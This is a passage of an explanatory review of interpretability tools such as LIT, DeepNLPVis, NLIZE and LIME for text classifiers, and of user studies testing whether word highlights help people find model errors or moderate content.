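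In a third case study, Tenney and colleagues searched the training data for the cause of a summarising model's error. The model had written that the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". LIT retrieved the 25 most similar training examples, which contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. They took this as a sign that the training data had made the model more likely to produce the phrase. The counts would be more informative alongside those from 25 random cricket reports, since "captain" is probably common in all of them.

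The developers have since renamed the tool. As of March 2026, PAIR-code's project page, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, lists support for images and tables as well as text, and includes examples for debugging the prompts of generative models. The quick-start demonstration still opens a small BERT-based classifier of film reviews. PAIR-code describes LIT as a research project by a small team and not an official Google product, so a company that builds its checks around LIT may have to maintain them itself.

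### From a wrong label to the training data

Developers often need to trace errors back to the training data. In *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 38 students and professionals who build language models. Of these, 78.9% said that current tools made it hard to find problems such as wrong labels in the training data. Only 34.2% used any tool designed for understanding models.

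Li and colleagues built DeepNLPVis, which lets a developer move between the whole collection of texts, a single text and a single word. It scores a word by adding random noise to the word's vector at some layer of the network and measuring how far the output moves:

$$\Delta s_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\phi(h_i+\varepsilon_i)-s}{\sigma_s}\right]$$

Here $h_i$ is the word's vector at that layer, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise, and $\phi$ is the rest of the network. The output $s$ is one class's score divided by the combined score of two classes, and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of $s$. The size of the result shows how much the word matters, and the sign shows which of the two classes it supports. Repeating the calculation at every layer shows where in the network a word switches from supporting one class to supporting the other.

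One developer with three years' experience used the tool on a BERT classifier of film reviews with 93.23% accuracy. He selected all the misclassified reviews and looked at the words that had contributed most to the predictions. "Superficial" was strongly negative until the last layer, where it turned positive. He opened the reviews containing the word, found that "a superficial way" was labeled positive and "the superficial way" was labeled negative, and corrected the labels.

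"Dvd" also stood out because it was strongly negative at every layer. It appeared in 39 negative and 14 positive training reviews. The developer concluded that the classifier had learned a shortcut, and he checked this on a positive review misclassified as negative. The display showed that "dvd" was negative from the first layer on and that it influenced the marker BERT uses to predict the label. He deleted the word from all 53 reviews.

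He might have been too quick to call "dvd" a shortcut, since "wait for the dvd" is a real criticism of a film in the cinema. He had earlier accepted that "care" counted as negative, because reviewers write "who cares" and "nobody cares". The proportions were similar, with 74% of reviews negative for "dvd" and 66% for "care" (191 negative and 100 positive). He treated the two words differently because of his own sense of what they mean, so another developer could have decided otherwise.

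In all, he corrected two conflicting labels and removed two words. After retraining, the classifier got eight reviews right that it had previously got wrong. These were apparently training reviews, and some may have counted as right only because he had changed their labels. He then added a small module to the network, and accuracy on the 1,821 unseen reviews rose to 93.92%, a gain of about 13 reviews. Li and colleagues don't report how much of that gain came from cleaning the data, so the case study shows that the tool can help someone find suspicious training examples, but not that correcting them improved the classifier.

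DeepNLPVis compares two classes at a time. This works for the four news categories in another of its case studies, where the developer found that the word "google" shifted predictions for business stories towards science and technology. But it is impractical for a bank's chatbot that sorts messages into 77 kinds of request, because 77 labels form 2,926 pairs. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) presents SemLa, a tool designed for such cases. SemLa places every text on a map according to the model's internal vectors, so that texts the model treats as similar lie close together. It prints a word over a region if the word is frequent there and rare elsewhere.

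Battogtokh and colleagues tested a BERT classifier on 3,080 messages to a bank. The model most often confused the labels for getting a spare card and for topping up an account by card. "Card" was more common in the messages that the model had labelled as top-ups. In one message about a spare card that the model had labelled as a top-up, the display linked "card" to the same word in a real top-up message. The researchers took this as confirmation that the word had misled the model. Replacing "card" in all the confused messages and counting the changed labels would test this more directly.

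Because scoring methods disagree, SemLa also gives each word a bar with one segment per method. A reader can see whether the word looks important under all of them or whether just one accounts for the bar's height.

### Finding the faulty sentence in a long prompt

When people classify texts by prompting a language model, a wrong answer may come from an error in the prompt's instructions, solved examples or background documents. Sequence Salience, the 2024 extension of LIT, is meant to help users find such errors. The user selects part of the model's answer, and the tool colours the earlier text by its influence on that part, adding up token scores for whole sentences or paragraphs.

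In a worked example, a developer wants a model to recommend dishes. The prompt contains three solved examples, one about a customer who dislikes onions. The analysis in that example correctly identifies onions in onion soup, but the recommendation below it reads "You have to try it". The model then recommends a quiche to a customer who can't eat eggs. When the developer selects the quiche recommendation, the analysis of the onion soup turns dark. The mistake is in the next line, so the developer finds it only by reading on from the highlighted sentence.

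The developer then adds two principles to the prompt. One is to be brief, and the other is to be clear about whether a dish suits someone's dietary restrictions. The new answer is "Not suitable for you", and the colours show strong influence from the principle about diets. But the developer added both at once, so to find out whether the one about diets was responsible, they would need to delete only that one and run the prompt again. This takes seconds in the same tool.

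Tenney and colleagues also describe a case in which a change to the prompt improved the highlights but didn't correct the answer. A small model from Google's Gemma family got a school arithmetic problem wrong, and the highlights were spread evenly over all the earlier numbers. The developer guessed that special calculation marks in the prompt were interfering, and removed them. The highlights then concentrated on the numbers needed for the calculation, but the answer was still wrong.

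The user can also replace the model's answer with a different one. The colours then show which parts of the prompt would support that answer. This could help a developer find out why a model keeps missing a label, or which sentence might push it towards a harmful one.

### Editing the words and then the attention

The edits so far changed a text by hand, one word at a time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NLIZE*, automated this for language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their system replaces nouns and verbs with synonyms from a dictionary database, one word per sentence pair, and reports how often the label survives:

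$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{edited pairs that keep the original label}}{\text{all edited pairs}}$$

A stability of 0.8 means that 80 of 100 edited pairs kept their label. Liu and colleagues warn that stability is unreliable with fewer than ten edits. They computed it for about 10,000 sentence pairs and found that predictions of "follows from" were much less stable than predictions of the other two labels. This may not be the model's fault, because an edit can change the correct label. "A kid ate fruit" follows from "A boy ate an apple", but it stops following if "fruit" is replaced with a narrower word, and a good model should then change its label.

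In one of the clearer failures, one sentence described a child making a snowball "in a large pile of snow", and the other said almost the same thing. Replacing "pile" with "heap" in the second sentence changed the prediction from "follows from" to "neither".

NLIZE shows attention weights between the words of the two sentences, so it isn't a word-relevance display, but it lets the user change the weights and rerun the rest of the network. In the snow example, the model had not matched "heap" with "pile". Raising the weight between them by hand moved the prediction only to the border between the two labels, so the poor match was at most part of the cause.

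In another pair, the first sentence described a woman in a green jacket drinking tea, and the second described her drinking green tea. The model wrongly predicted that the second followed from the first. It had matched the two uses of "green", and setting the weight on that match to zero corrected the label. The same kind of edit failed to correct the prediction in the earlier example, which illustrates why the dispute over attention is hard to settle with examples.

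Liu and colleagues also let the user drag a wrong prediction to the right label. The software then looks for the smallest change to the network that would produce it:

$$\min_{W'} \; C\,J(W') + \lVert W' - W_0\rVert^2$$

$W_0$ is the network's original weights and $W'$ the new ones. $J$ measures how wrong the new prediction is, and $C$ sets how much that matters compared with keeping the weights close to the originals. The network has three stages, which encode the words, match them through attention, and classify the pair. For one wrong prediction, the software tried all seven combinations of stages that could be allowed to change. Every combination fixed the label except attention alone. The advising experts suggested that attention combines word meanings but doesn't create them, though one sentence pair is very little evidence for this.

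The quality of the automatic edits limits this kind of investigation, since the dictionary often supplies obscure synonyms. *Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a related software library that also paraphrases sentences by translating them into other languages and back. This gives more natural text, but it changes several words at once, so the analyst can't tell which of them mattered.

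### Testing a hypothesis inside the model

Interviews in *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) give some idea of how people's reasoning changes when they can intervene inside a network. Eight machine learning researchers and engineers debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The study used images and internal components rather than highlighted words. Each component is a pattern that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a woman or printed lettering. The software ranked the components by their contribution to the prediction, much as a bar chart ranks words.

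The participants also had a slider for each component, which changed its activity $a$ to

$$a' = a(1+m)$$

with $m$ between −1, which switches the component off, and 1, which doubles it. There were two faults to find. In one task, words printed over a picture led the model to the wrong class. In the other, replacing a man with a woman moved the prediction to a lower-status job. Participants first explored each fault using only the rankings and example images, and got the sliders when they had a hypothesis or were stuck.

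With the rankings alone, all eight participants looked for associations between components and predictions. Two expressed strong trust in the explanations at that stage because the explanations seemed consistent with what they saw. Once they had the sliders, all eight changed a component and checked the result, and six based their trust on how the model responded. One participant who had trusted the explanations for being consistent now valued being able to check whether the prediction changed.

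All eight participants corrected both faults, taking an average of 2.1 attempts for the printed words and 1.5 for the gender bias. But one fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without working out what it was. Correcting a prediction is evidently easier than explaining it. In the two-word classifier from earlier, switching off "not" changes the label of "not good" from negative to positive, although the classifier had used the word correctly. Any component with a large enough contribution can flip a label, whether or not it is at fault.

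Seven of the eight mainly switched components off, and only two tried strengthening the ones that supported the right answer. Labarta and colleagues suspect their interface encouraged this, since it ranked components by their contribution to the wrong prediction. Displays that rank words by their support for a wrong label may influence analysts in the same way.

Five participants pointed out limits to what their tests showed, without any prompting, and three said that correcting single cases doesn't show that a repair will work on others. One wanted a score showing how each change would affect the model's other predictions. This is the counting step again, which is still needed when people intervene inside the model.

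The sliders always came second, so some of the change in reasoning may reflect practice. Both faults were also visible in the pictures. One participant asked for a case they "genuinely could not figure out" alone, which would have been a much better test of whether the sliders help.

### Written summaries of heatmaps

Analysts who find the displays hard to read could have a language model describe them. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web tool that does this. ELIA scores the words of a prompt using gradients, integrated gradients or deletion, and draws a heatmap of their influence on each word of the answer. A second, larger model then receives the heatmap image and a list of the highest scores, and writes a plain-language summary.

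The summary could be wrong about the heatmap, so ELIA checks it. The larger model splits its own text into separate claims. Software compares the numerical claims with the scores, and the model judges the vaguer ones under fixed rules. These are the shares of claims that passed:

| Scores behind the heatmap | Claims that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 59 of 68 | 86.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 56 of 61 | 91.8% |
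| Deletion | 66 of 75 | 88.0% |

Altogether, 23 of 204 claims failed, or about one in nine. A summary with several claims will therefore often contain a mistake, so it is useful that ELIA marks the failed ones.

Eidt and Feldhus call this a faithfulness check, but it only compares the summary with the heatmap and doesn't test whether the heatmap reflects the model. It can also mark a claim as verified without fully testing it. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one summary said that "of" helped connect "capital" to "France" and ensured that the model produced "Paris". ELIA marked this claim as verified because the average score of "of" was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. That score shows at most that "of" had some influence. Testing whether it connected the other two words would require deleting or replacing it, which the check didn't do.

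Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried ELIA for about an hour. They answered three multiple-choice questions about each of its three pages, one of which showed the heatmaps. Students with the least experience of language models got 95% right, those with intermediate experience 98%, and the most experienced 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the summaries helped close the gap between novices and experts. But every student had the summaries, and the questions may have been easy. Even with the summaries, the heatmap page got the lowest rating for ease of use, a median of 3 out of 5.

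### Experiments on finding and repairing faults

The evidence that these systems help people is thin:

| System | People who tried it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| LIT (2020) | None reported | The developers worked through examples |
| Sequence Salience (2024) | None reported | The developers worked through examples |
| DeepNLPVis (2022) | 5 experts | Two carried out case studies, and all five gave interviews |
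| NLIZE (2019) | 9 researchers and students | Four commented on a demonstration, and five used the tool for 30 minutes |
| SemLa (2024) | 6 experts | They did set tasks and answered survey questions, over two rounds |
| ELIA (2026) | 18 undergraduates | They answered questions and rated the pages |

None of these studies compared people who had the tool with people who didn't. Some of the experts who assessed DeepNLPVis and SemLa had also helped to define what the tools should do, which probably made their opinions more favourable. Praise from such people shows that a tool suits the way they work, but not that it helps them find more faults in a model.

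Some experiments did measure whether explanations help people find faults, starting with the LIME paper of 2016. Its classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism relied on header words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism group. To measure how badly this would hurt the classifier elsewhere, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the misleading words by hand:

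| Classifier | Newsgroup posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The classifier that was more accurate on the newsgroup posts was the worse one for web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people from an online marketplace, who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts, to choose between the two classifiers using explanations of their predictions. Each person saw the six words most important to each classifier's prediction for each of six posts, then said which classifier would do better in the real world. A hundred people did this under each of four conditions, which combined two ways of scoring words with two ways of selecting posts.

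Most people chose correctly in every condition. They did best with LIME's scores and with posts selected to cover many important words, so the choice of examples matters. But no group saw the posts without explanations, and the rival scoring method, which removed the strongest words one at a time, also worked well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that lists of words can help people spot a bad classifier, but weaker evidence that LIME is needed to produce those lists.

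In the next experiment, people tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explanations and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The software retrained a classifier for each person and showed each new version to five more people. Repeating this once more produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, and the average accuracy on the web pages improved. With the better selection of posts, people removed about 200 words on each path, compared with 157 when the software selected posts at random. Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the people and 68 by all of them. Headers and the names of frequent posters are easy to recognise as irrelevant to religion, which probably explains much of this agreement.

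Both experiments used a support vector machine that treats words as separate features, so deleting a word from the training data removes its effect completely. The third used a neural network's image features and a shortcut that Ribeiro and colleagues had planted. They trained a classifier on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Then they showed 27 people ten predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with the important parts of each picture visible:

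| Answer | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the same people answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. Snow is also easier to recognise as a shortcut than a highlighted full stop.

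Deleting words is harder with a neural network, because its internal features respond to many words and phrases at once. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people remove features instead. For each feature in a layer near the end of the network, people see a word cloud of the phrases that activate it. If the words have nothing to do with the task, they can disable the feature, and the software then retrains the last layer. People used *FIND* to improve text classifiers whose training data was biased or differed from the texts they would later classify.

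Unlike a single highlighted text, a word cloud shows what one feature responds to across many texts, and disabling the feature affects every prediction that uses it. But a feature may respond to both sensible and irrelevant words, and a person who can only keep or disable the whole feature can't remove its response to the irrelevant words alone. The classifiers were also small convolutional networks, and a modern transformer has far too many internal features for anyone to inspect one word cloud at a time.

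In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) ran the hardest test of whether highlights teach people how a model behaves. Crowd workers predicted whether a classifier would label new hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and edited reviews to make the classifier less confident in its original label. They saw the highlights only during a training phase, so in the test phase they had to rely on what they had learned.

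For a simple linear classifier, which gives each word one fixed weight, people who had seen the weights lowered its confidence more than people who had seen no explanation. For a BERT classifier, the usual highlights for individual reviews gave no such advantage. But when Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed participants its weights instead, the participants could lower BERT's confidence effectively.

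The simplified linear copy taught people more about BERT than highlights computed from BERT itself, probably because highlights for one review describe only that review. In the two-word classifier, deleting "good" raises the score of "not good" but lowers the score of "good" alone, so someone who learned from the first text would edit the second wrongly. The linear copy gives each word one weight that holds roughly across all reviews, and people can remember a list of such words and reuse it.

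The result suggests that people are unlikely to learn how a model behaves in general by looking through many highlighted texts. Highlights may still help someone who is editing the text they are looking at, as the analysts using LIT did. A tool could also show, beside each text, the words with the largest weights in a linear model that imitates the classifier, provided its developers first check that both models' predictions change in similar ways when people edit those words.

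## Deciding whether to accept a single prediction

A content moderator has to accept the classifier's label, reject it, or pass the post to someone else, and seldom has time to edit the post and see how the classifier responds. Highlights have sometimes made people's decisions faster, but in most experiments they haven't made them more accurate, even though seeing a bad reason for a label should help people recognize that the label is wrong.

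### A procedure for one text

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, show a book review that a classifier wrongly labelled positive, with 62.7% confidence. The display marked the most positive sentence in one colour and the most negative in another. With only the positive sentence marked, a hurried reader could easily have stopped at the praise. A careful reader would take such a review in this order:

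1. Read the whole text and decide on a label before looking at the classifier's. If the display allows it, switch the colours off.
2. Look at the predicted label and its confidence. At 62.7%, the classifier should be wrong more than a third of the time.
3. Check the words that count for the label and those that count against it. Ask whether each one has the meaning in this sentence that the label requires.
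4. Look for words without colour that influenced your own reading, such as a "not", a sarcastic phrase, or a last sentence that takes back the praise.
5. Accept the label if it survives these checks, and reject it if you can say what the classifier got wrong. If you disagree but can't say why, or the answer depends on something outside the text, escalate.

Judging the text first matters because people rely on whichever answer they see first, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Bansal and colleagues think that a label and highlights over the text make it almost impossible to reason independently. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, also suggest asking for a person's own answer before showing the classifier's. Neither group tested this, and it would take up some of the time the display might save.

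Confidence is useful only if it matches how often the classifier is right. Bansal and colleagues used RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, whose confidence figures were poor until the researchers adjusted them using reviews with known labels. Some participants trusted any prediction with confidence above a personal cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%. With unadjusted figures, such a cut-off could be badly wrong.

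It helps to look up the score of any coloured word that seems decisive, because readers tend to overrate long words whatever their shade.

### What highlights cannot show

Sometimes whether a prediction is correct depends on a fact outside the text, which no display of the text can show. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, studied hotel reviews, half of them written by people who had only imagined their stay. They point out that someone could copy a genuine review and post it as their own. The copy would be deceptive but have the same words and highlights as the original, so a reader would need outside evidence, such as a booking record, to tell them apart.

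Highlights also can't show that a label's definition is wrong for the reader's purpose. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a classifier on news-site comments scored for toxicity from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic. A comment that scored 0.45 therefore counted as non-toxic, although a forum for teenagers might well want to remove it. The highlights could faithfully show which words led the classifier to "non-toxic" even if that label was useless to the forum.

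In both situations the reader needs to look elsewhere, and people seem willing to do so when it is easy. Sun describes a fact-checking experiment in which 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim they assessed, and only three of 208 never opened either. Participants reported finding the evidence useful more often than anything else they were given, including written explanations.

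Colours can help by showing people what to check. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents with the help of a language model's answers. Some of those answers contained planted errors, and the participants could open the source documents. They got 78.1% of the questions right without highlighting, 84.4% when the display coloured sentences that a second check had found doubtful, and 87.5% when it used separate colours for "contradicts the source" and "not in the source", though the difference between one colour and two could be chance.

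These colours marked doubtful sentences, not the words behind a classifier's label. They were also unusually reliable, since the check was correct for 96.5% of sentences. A moderator can't count on word scores to be that reliable.

### Highlights beside an unreliable classifier

Carton and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of highlights in moderation. They had 54 people rate each of 96 Wikipedia comments. They then asked another 480 people to predict what share of the raters had found each comment toxic: under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75%, or over 75%. Each person judged 48 comments and saw one of six displays.

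In the classifier, one recurrent network chose passages and a second predicted toxicity from those passages alone. The highlights therefore showed exactly which words the prediction could draw on. If the highlights failed to help, unfaithful relevance scores would not be the obvious reason.

On ordinary comments, this classifier picked the right band 86% of the time. Carton and colleagues chose many comments that it got wrong, because they wanted to know whether people could overrule its mistakes. They aimed for 50% accuracy, but the classifier matched the new ratings on only 37.5% of the chosen comments. The instructions warned that the classifier was "not entirely reliable".

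| What people saw | Correct | Agreed with the classifier | Band too low | Band too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and only the most toxic passage | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
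| Prediction and toxic keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

(Carton and colleagues call the two kinds of error false negatives and false positives. In every row they add up with the correct answers to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of all answers.)

Showing the prediction raised agreement with the classifier by ten percentage points. People became more accurate where the classifier was right and less accurate where it was wrong, and overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Adding highlights to the prediction left accuracy at about 52% and agreement at about 53%. The highlights cut the time per comment from 11.9 to 10.0 seconds, but the prediction alone had slowed people down, so those who also saw highlights were only as fast as people who saw just the comment, and no more accurate.

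When people saw highlights without a prediction, they put fewer comments in too high a toxicity band and more in too low a band. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the passages highlighted in red and missed toxic content elsewhere.

The classifier also tended to highlight nothing in comments it scored as non-toxic, so a comment without highlights hinted at the prediction even when the display didn't state one. When predictions were visible, highlights made people more willing to disagree with "toxic" and less willing to disagree with "non-toxic". People examined the marked words critically but didn't ask what the classifier had overlooked, so the search for unmarked words deserves its own step. On a platform where missing a threat is worse than removing a harmless joke, such a display could do harm without changing overall accuracy.

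The keyword highlights came from a much simpler model and sometimes didn't match the prediction beside them, yet people did about as well with them. One reason may be that most people can find the insult in a comment without highlights, and highlights don't help with the harder task of guessing whether 40% or 60% of strangers would object to it.

The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so it could have missed a smaller one. The participants were untrained and saw comments without the surrounding conversation. A trained moderator with a better classifier might use highlights differently.

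### One class, two classes, or both only when in doubt

Bansal and colleagues asked whether people and a model could do better together than either alone. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. Two involved judging the sentiment of beer reviews and book reviews, with highlighted words. The third used logic questions from the Law School Admission Test, with short written reasons instead of highlights, because it isn't clear how to highlight a contradiction between two arguments.

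Each sentiment task used 50 reviews, chosen so that the classifier got 84% of them right, about as many as an unaided person. Participants learned after each review whether their answer was correct. They earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90% of the reviews right, which they couldn't do by copying the classifier.

Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some people saw nothing else, and the others also got one of these explanations:

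- **One class:** The display highlighted words that supported the predicted label.
- **Two classes:** It also highlighted words that supported the other label, in a second colour.
- **Adaptive:** It highlighted one class when the classifier was confident and both when it was not. The cut-off was about 89%, which split the reviews in half.

On beer reviews, people without help were right 82% of the time. When they saw the classifier's label and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the classifier alone. When they also saw one-class highlights, they were right 88% of the time. No explanation did significantly better than the label and confidence on any of the three tasks.

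On beer reviews and the law test, one-class explanations helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. A small gain on correct predictions can hide a large loss on wrong ones, because there are so many more correct ones. Of the 50 reviews, the classifier labelled 42 correctly and 8 wrongly. If highlights made people 2 points more accurate on the 42 and 10.5 points less accurate on the 8, their overall accuracy would stay the same:

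$$0.84 \times 2 - 0.16 \times 10.5 = 0$$

With the highlights, a company's staff would accept more wrong labels, but overall accuracy would stay about the same. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would therefore conclude that the highlights had no effect.

Two-class highlights were meant to counter this by also showing the words that support the other label. In a pilot study with a simpler classifier, they did less harm than one-class highlights when the label was wrong, but they also helped less when it was right. The adaptive display was designed to combine the advantages of both. It made people agree less often with low-confidence predictions but didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

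The mix of predictions in the two halves helps explain why. The low-confidence half contained seven of the eight errors but also 18 correct predictions, so someone who rejected every label in it would have been wrong 18 times out of 25. Low confidence is therefore useful only if the person can then work out the right label. The eighth error was in the high-confidence half, where the adaptive display showed only the argument for the wrong label.

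The exception was book reviews, where one-class highlights raised people's accuracy when the classifier was wrong by 5% compared with confidence alone. People would have avoided most of the classifier's book-review errors by themselves, and participants learned after each review whether they and the classifier had been right. Bansal and colleagues suspect that these obvious errors taught people to rely on the classifier less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book-review participants said they mostly ignored its help, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the law test. Moderators rarely get such quick feedback, so they may not learn to rely less on a classifier that makes obvious errors.

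More recent experiments with language models have also found little gain in accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made people follow the model more, but much of that increase came when the model was wrong, and accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared written reasons with highlights. In their study, 95 people judged, with GPT-4's help, whether tutors had praised students effectively. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, but written reasons made people accept more wrong answers, while highlights didn't. GPT-4 chose the highlights when asked to mark the good parts of the praise, so they didn't measure how much each word contributed to its answer. The highlights raised the average time per judgement from about 6 or 7 seconds to 11 or 12,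 whereas highlights had saved time in Carton and colleagues' study. The tutors' messages were probably too short for anyone to save time by skimming.

### When "explanations help" means following a better model

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal and colleagues collected a number of them and compared three figures that readers seldom see together. The last row adds their own result for beer reviews, with the label and confidence but no highlights:

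| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews (2018) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Deceptive hotel reviews (2020) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Beer reviews (2021) | 82% | 84% | 89% |

In each of the earlier studies, people did better with the model than alone, but the model alone would have done better than both. When a model is more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their scores, whether or not they have understood anything.

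Lai and Tan's hotel reviews show how far this can go. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, not a neural network. People did no better than chance without help (51.1%), and reached 61.9% when they saw the predicted label. With highlights as well, they reached 72.5%, which looks like a clear success. These people agreed with the classifier 78.7% of the time. Suppose their agreement had nothing to do with whether the classifier was right. They would then have been correct whenever they followed a right label or rejected a wrong one:

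$$0.787 \times 0.87 + 0.213 \times 0.13 = 0.712$$

Agreeing at that rate whether or not the label was correct would thus give 71.2%, almost as much as the 72.5% participants achieved. They agreed somewhat more often with correct labels than with wrong ones, but with real highlights the difference wasn't statistically significant. Highlights on random words also made people agree more (73.4%), though not as much as real ones.

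The 74.6% in Bansal and colleagues' table should be 72.5%, the figure for people who saw highlights. The people who reached 74.6% saw no highlights, only the label and a statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate. Stating the accuracy therefore worked about as well as highlighting the words. People may not have understood the number, though, because they followed the classifier more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. Adding "correct 5 out of 10 times" largely removed this effect, so a display that states an accuracy should probably give it in that form too.

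Hiding the predicted label doesn't solve the problem if the colours of the highlighted words reveal it. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), people took a short tutorial and then judged hotel reviews without seeing a label. Highlights in a single colour didn't significantly help them. Using red for words typical of deceptive reviews and green for words typical of genuine ones raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%, and adding the predicted label made no significant difference. A participant could infer the prediction by counting how many of the ten coloured words were red. Lai and Tan had avoided using two colours in their 2018 experiments because they would reveal the prediction.

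A moderator who is only guessing should follow a classifier that is right 87% of the time. But the moderator then adds nothing, and the experiment is no evidence that highlights help people catch mistakes. To show that, researchers have to measure moderators' accuracy separately on the predictions the classifier got wrong.

### Tasks where single words are not enough

A single word, such as "superb", is often enough to justify a film review's label, but other words need explanation. The linear classifier used by Lai and colleagues associated "Chicago" in hotel reviews with deception. This association is reasonable because people who imagine a stay in a Chicago hotel tend to name the city rather than particular places. Without knowing this, a reader would probably dismiss "Chicago" as an error.

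In interviews about the tutorials, all 12 participants who had learned from highlighted examples were confused about why the highlighted words mattered, and made up reasons to help them remember. The link between the word "Chicago" and deception also has a narrow range, since all the reviews were of Chicago hotels. In a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might only mean that the guest was comparing the two cities. A reader who has memorised "Chicago is deceptive" can't know when the rule no longer applies.

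People did better with highlights from the linear model than with those from BERT, even though BERT was right on 90.9% of the reviews and the linear model on 86.3%. This is probably because the linear model's word weights stay the same from one review to the next, as with the linear copy of BERT in the earlier hotel-review experiment.

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, looked for ways to explain puzzling predictive words. They trained linear classifiers on Amazon reviews and found that "problems" predicted a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" predicted a negative review, because people mostly mention fit when a part doesn't fit. The 300 participants judged individual words rather than highlighted texts. Without help, they correctly guessed whether a word predicted a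 positive or negative review half the time, which is no better than chance.

Some participants saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word. Others saw example reviews or typical phrases, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes". The chart helped people get the direction right, but they had trouble imagining when someone would use the word that way. Combining the chart with examples or phrases worked best. A word-relevance display could show both when a reader clicks on a word, which would make the third step of the procedure much easier.

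However, the chart could also lead people to accept a shortcut, because a shortcut's chart could be equally lopsided. Qu and colleagues chose only words that improved the classifier, so people in their study were never wrong to accept them. The chart shows that a pattern exists in the training data, but the reader still has to judge whether it applies to the text on the screen.

Toxicity lies somewhere in between, because slurs and insults are often decisive but much abuse contains neither. Dhara and Sheth examined the errors of a RoBERTa classifier on 4,000 comments. Its accuracy was high, at 94%, partly because most comments were harmless. It flagged 314 comments, of which 118 were not toxic, and missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments.

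In the false alarms Dhara and Sheth looked at, the scores were concentrated on a single trigger, such as a swear word or a political term. In the toxic comments the classifier missed, the scores were weak and scattered. This matches what Carton and colleagues found, since a display would have little to show a moderator in the comments where the classifier had overlooked something. But Dhara and Sheth worked from selected examples and don't report how often each pattern occurred. A correct "non-toxic" label may well come with weak, scattered scores too, so a pale display doesn't by itself mean that the classifier missed something.

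A strong score on one word is easier to act on, because the moderator can check whether that word is offensive in this sentence and reject the label if it isn't.

Some toxic posts contain no toxic word. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BIASX*, give the example of telling a woman to let one of the boys carry something because it is too heavy for her. Highlighting "heavy" or "boys" wouldn't explain what is wrong with the remark. Their system instead states which group a post targets and what it implies, in this case that women are physically weak.

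They had 454 people moderate 30 posts, choosing among four responses from allowing a post to blocking it. Some people saw explanations written by two of the researchers, and others saw explanations from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, or only the name of the targeted group:

| Explanation | Subtly toxic posts | Harmless posts that look toxic | Easy posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
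| Targeted group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% |
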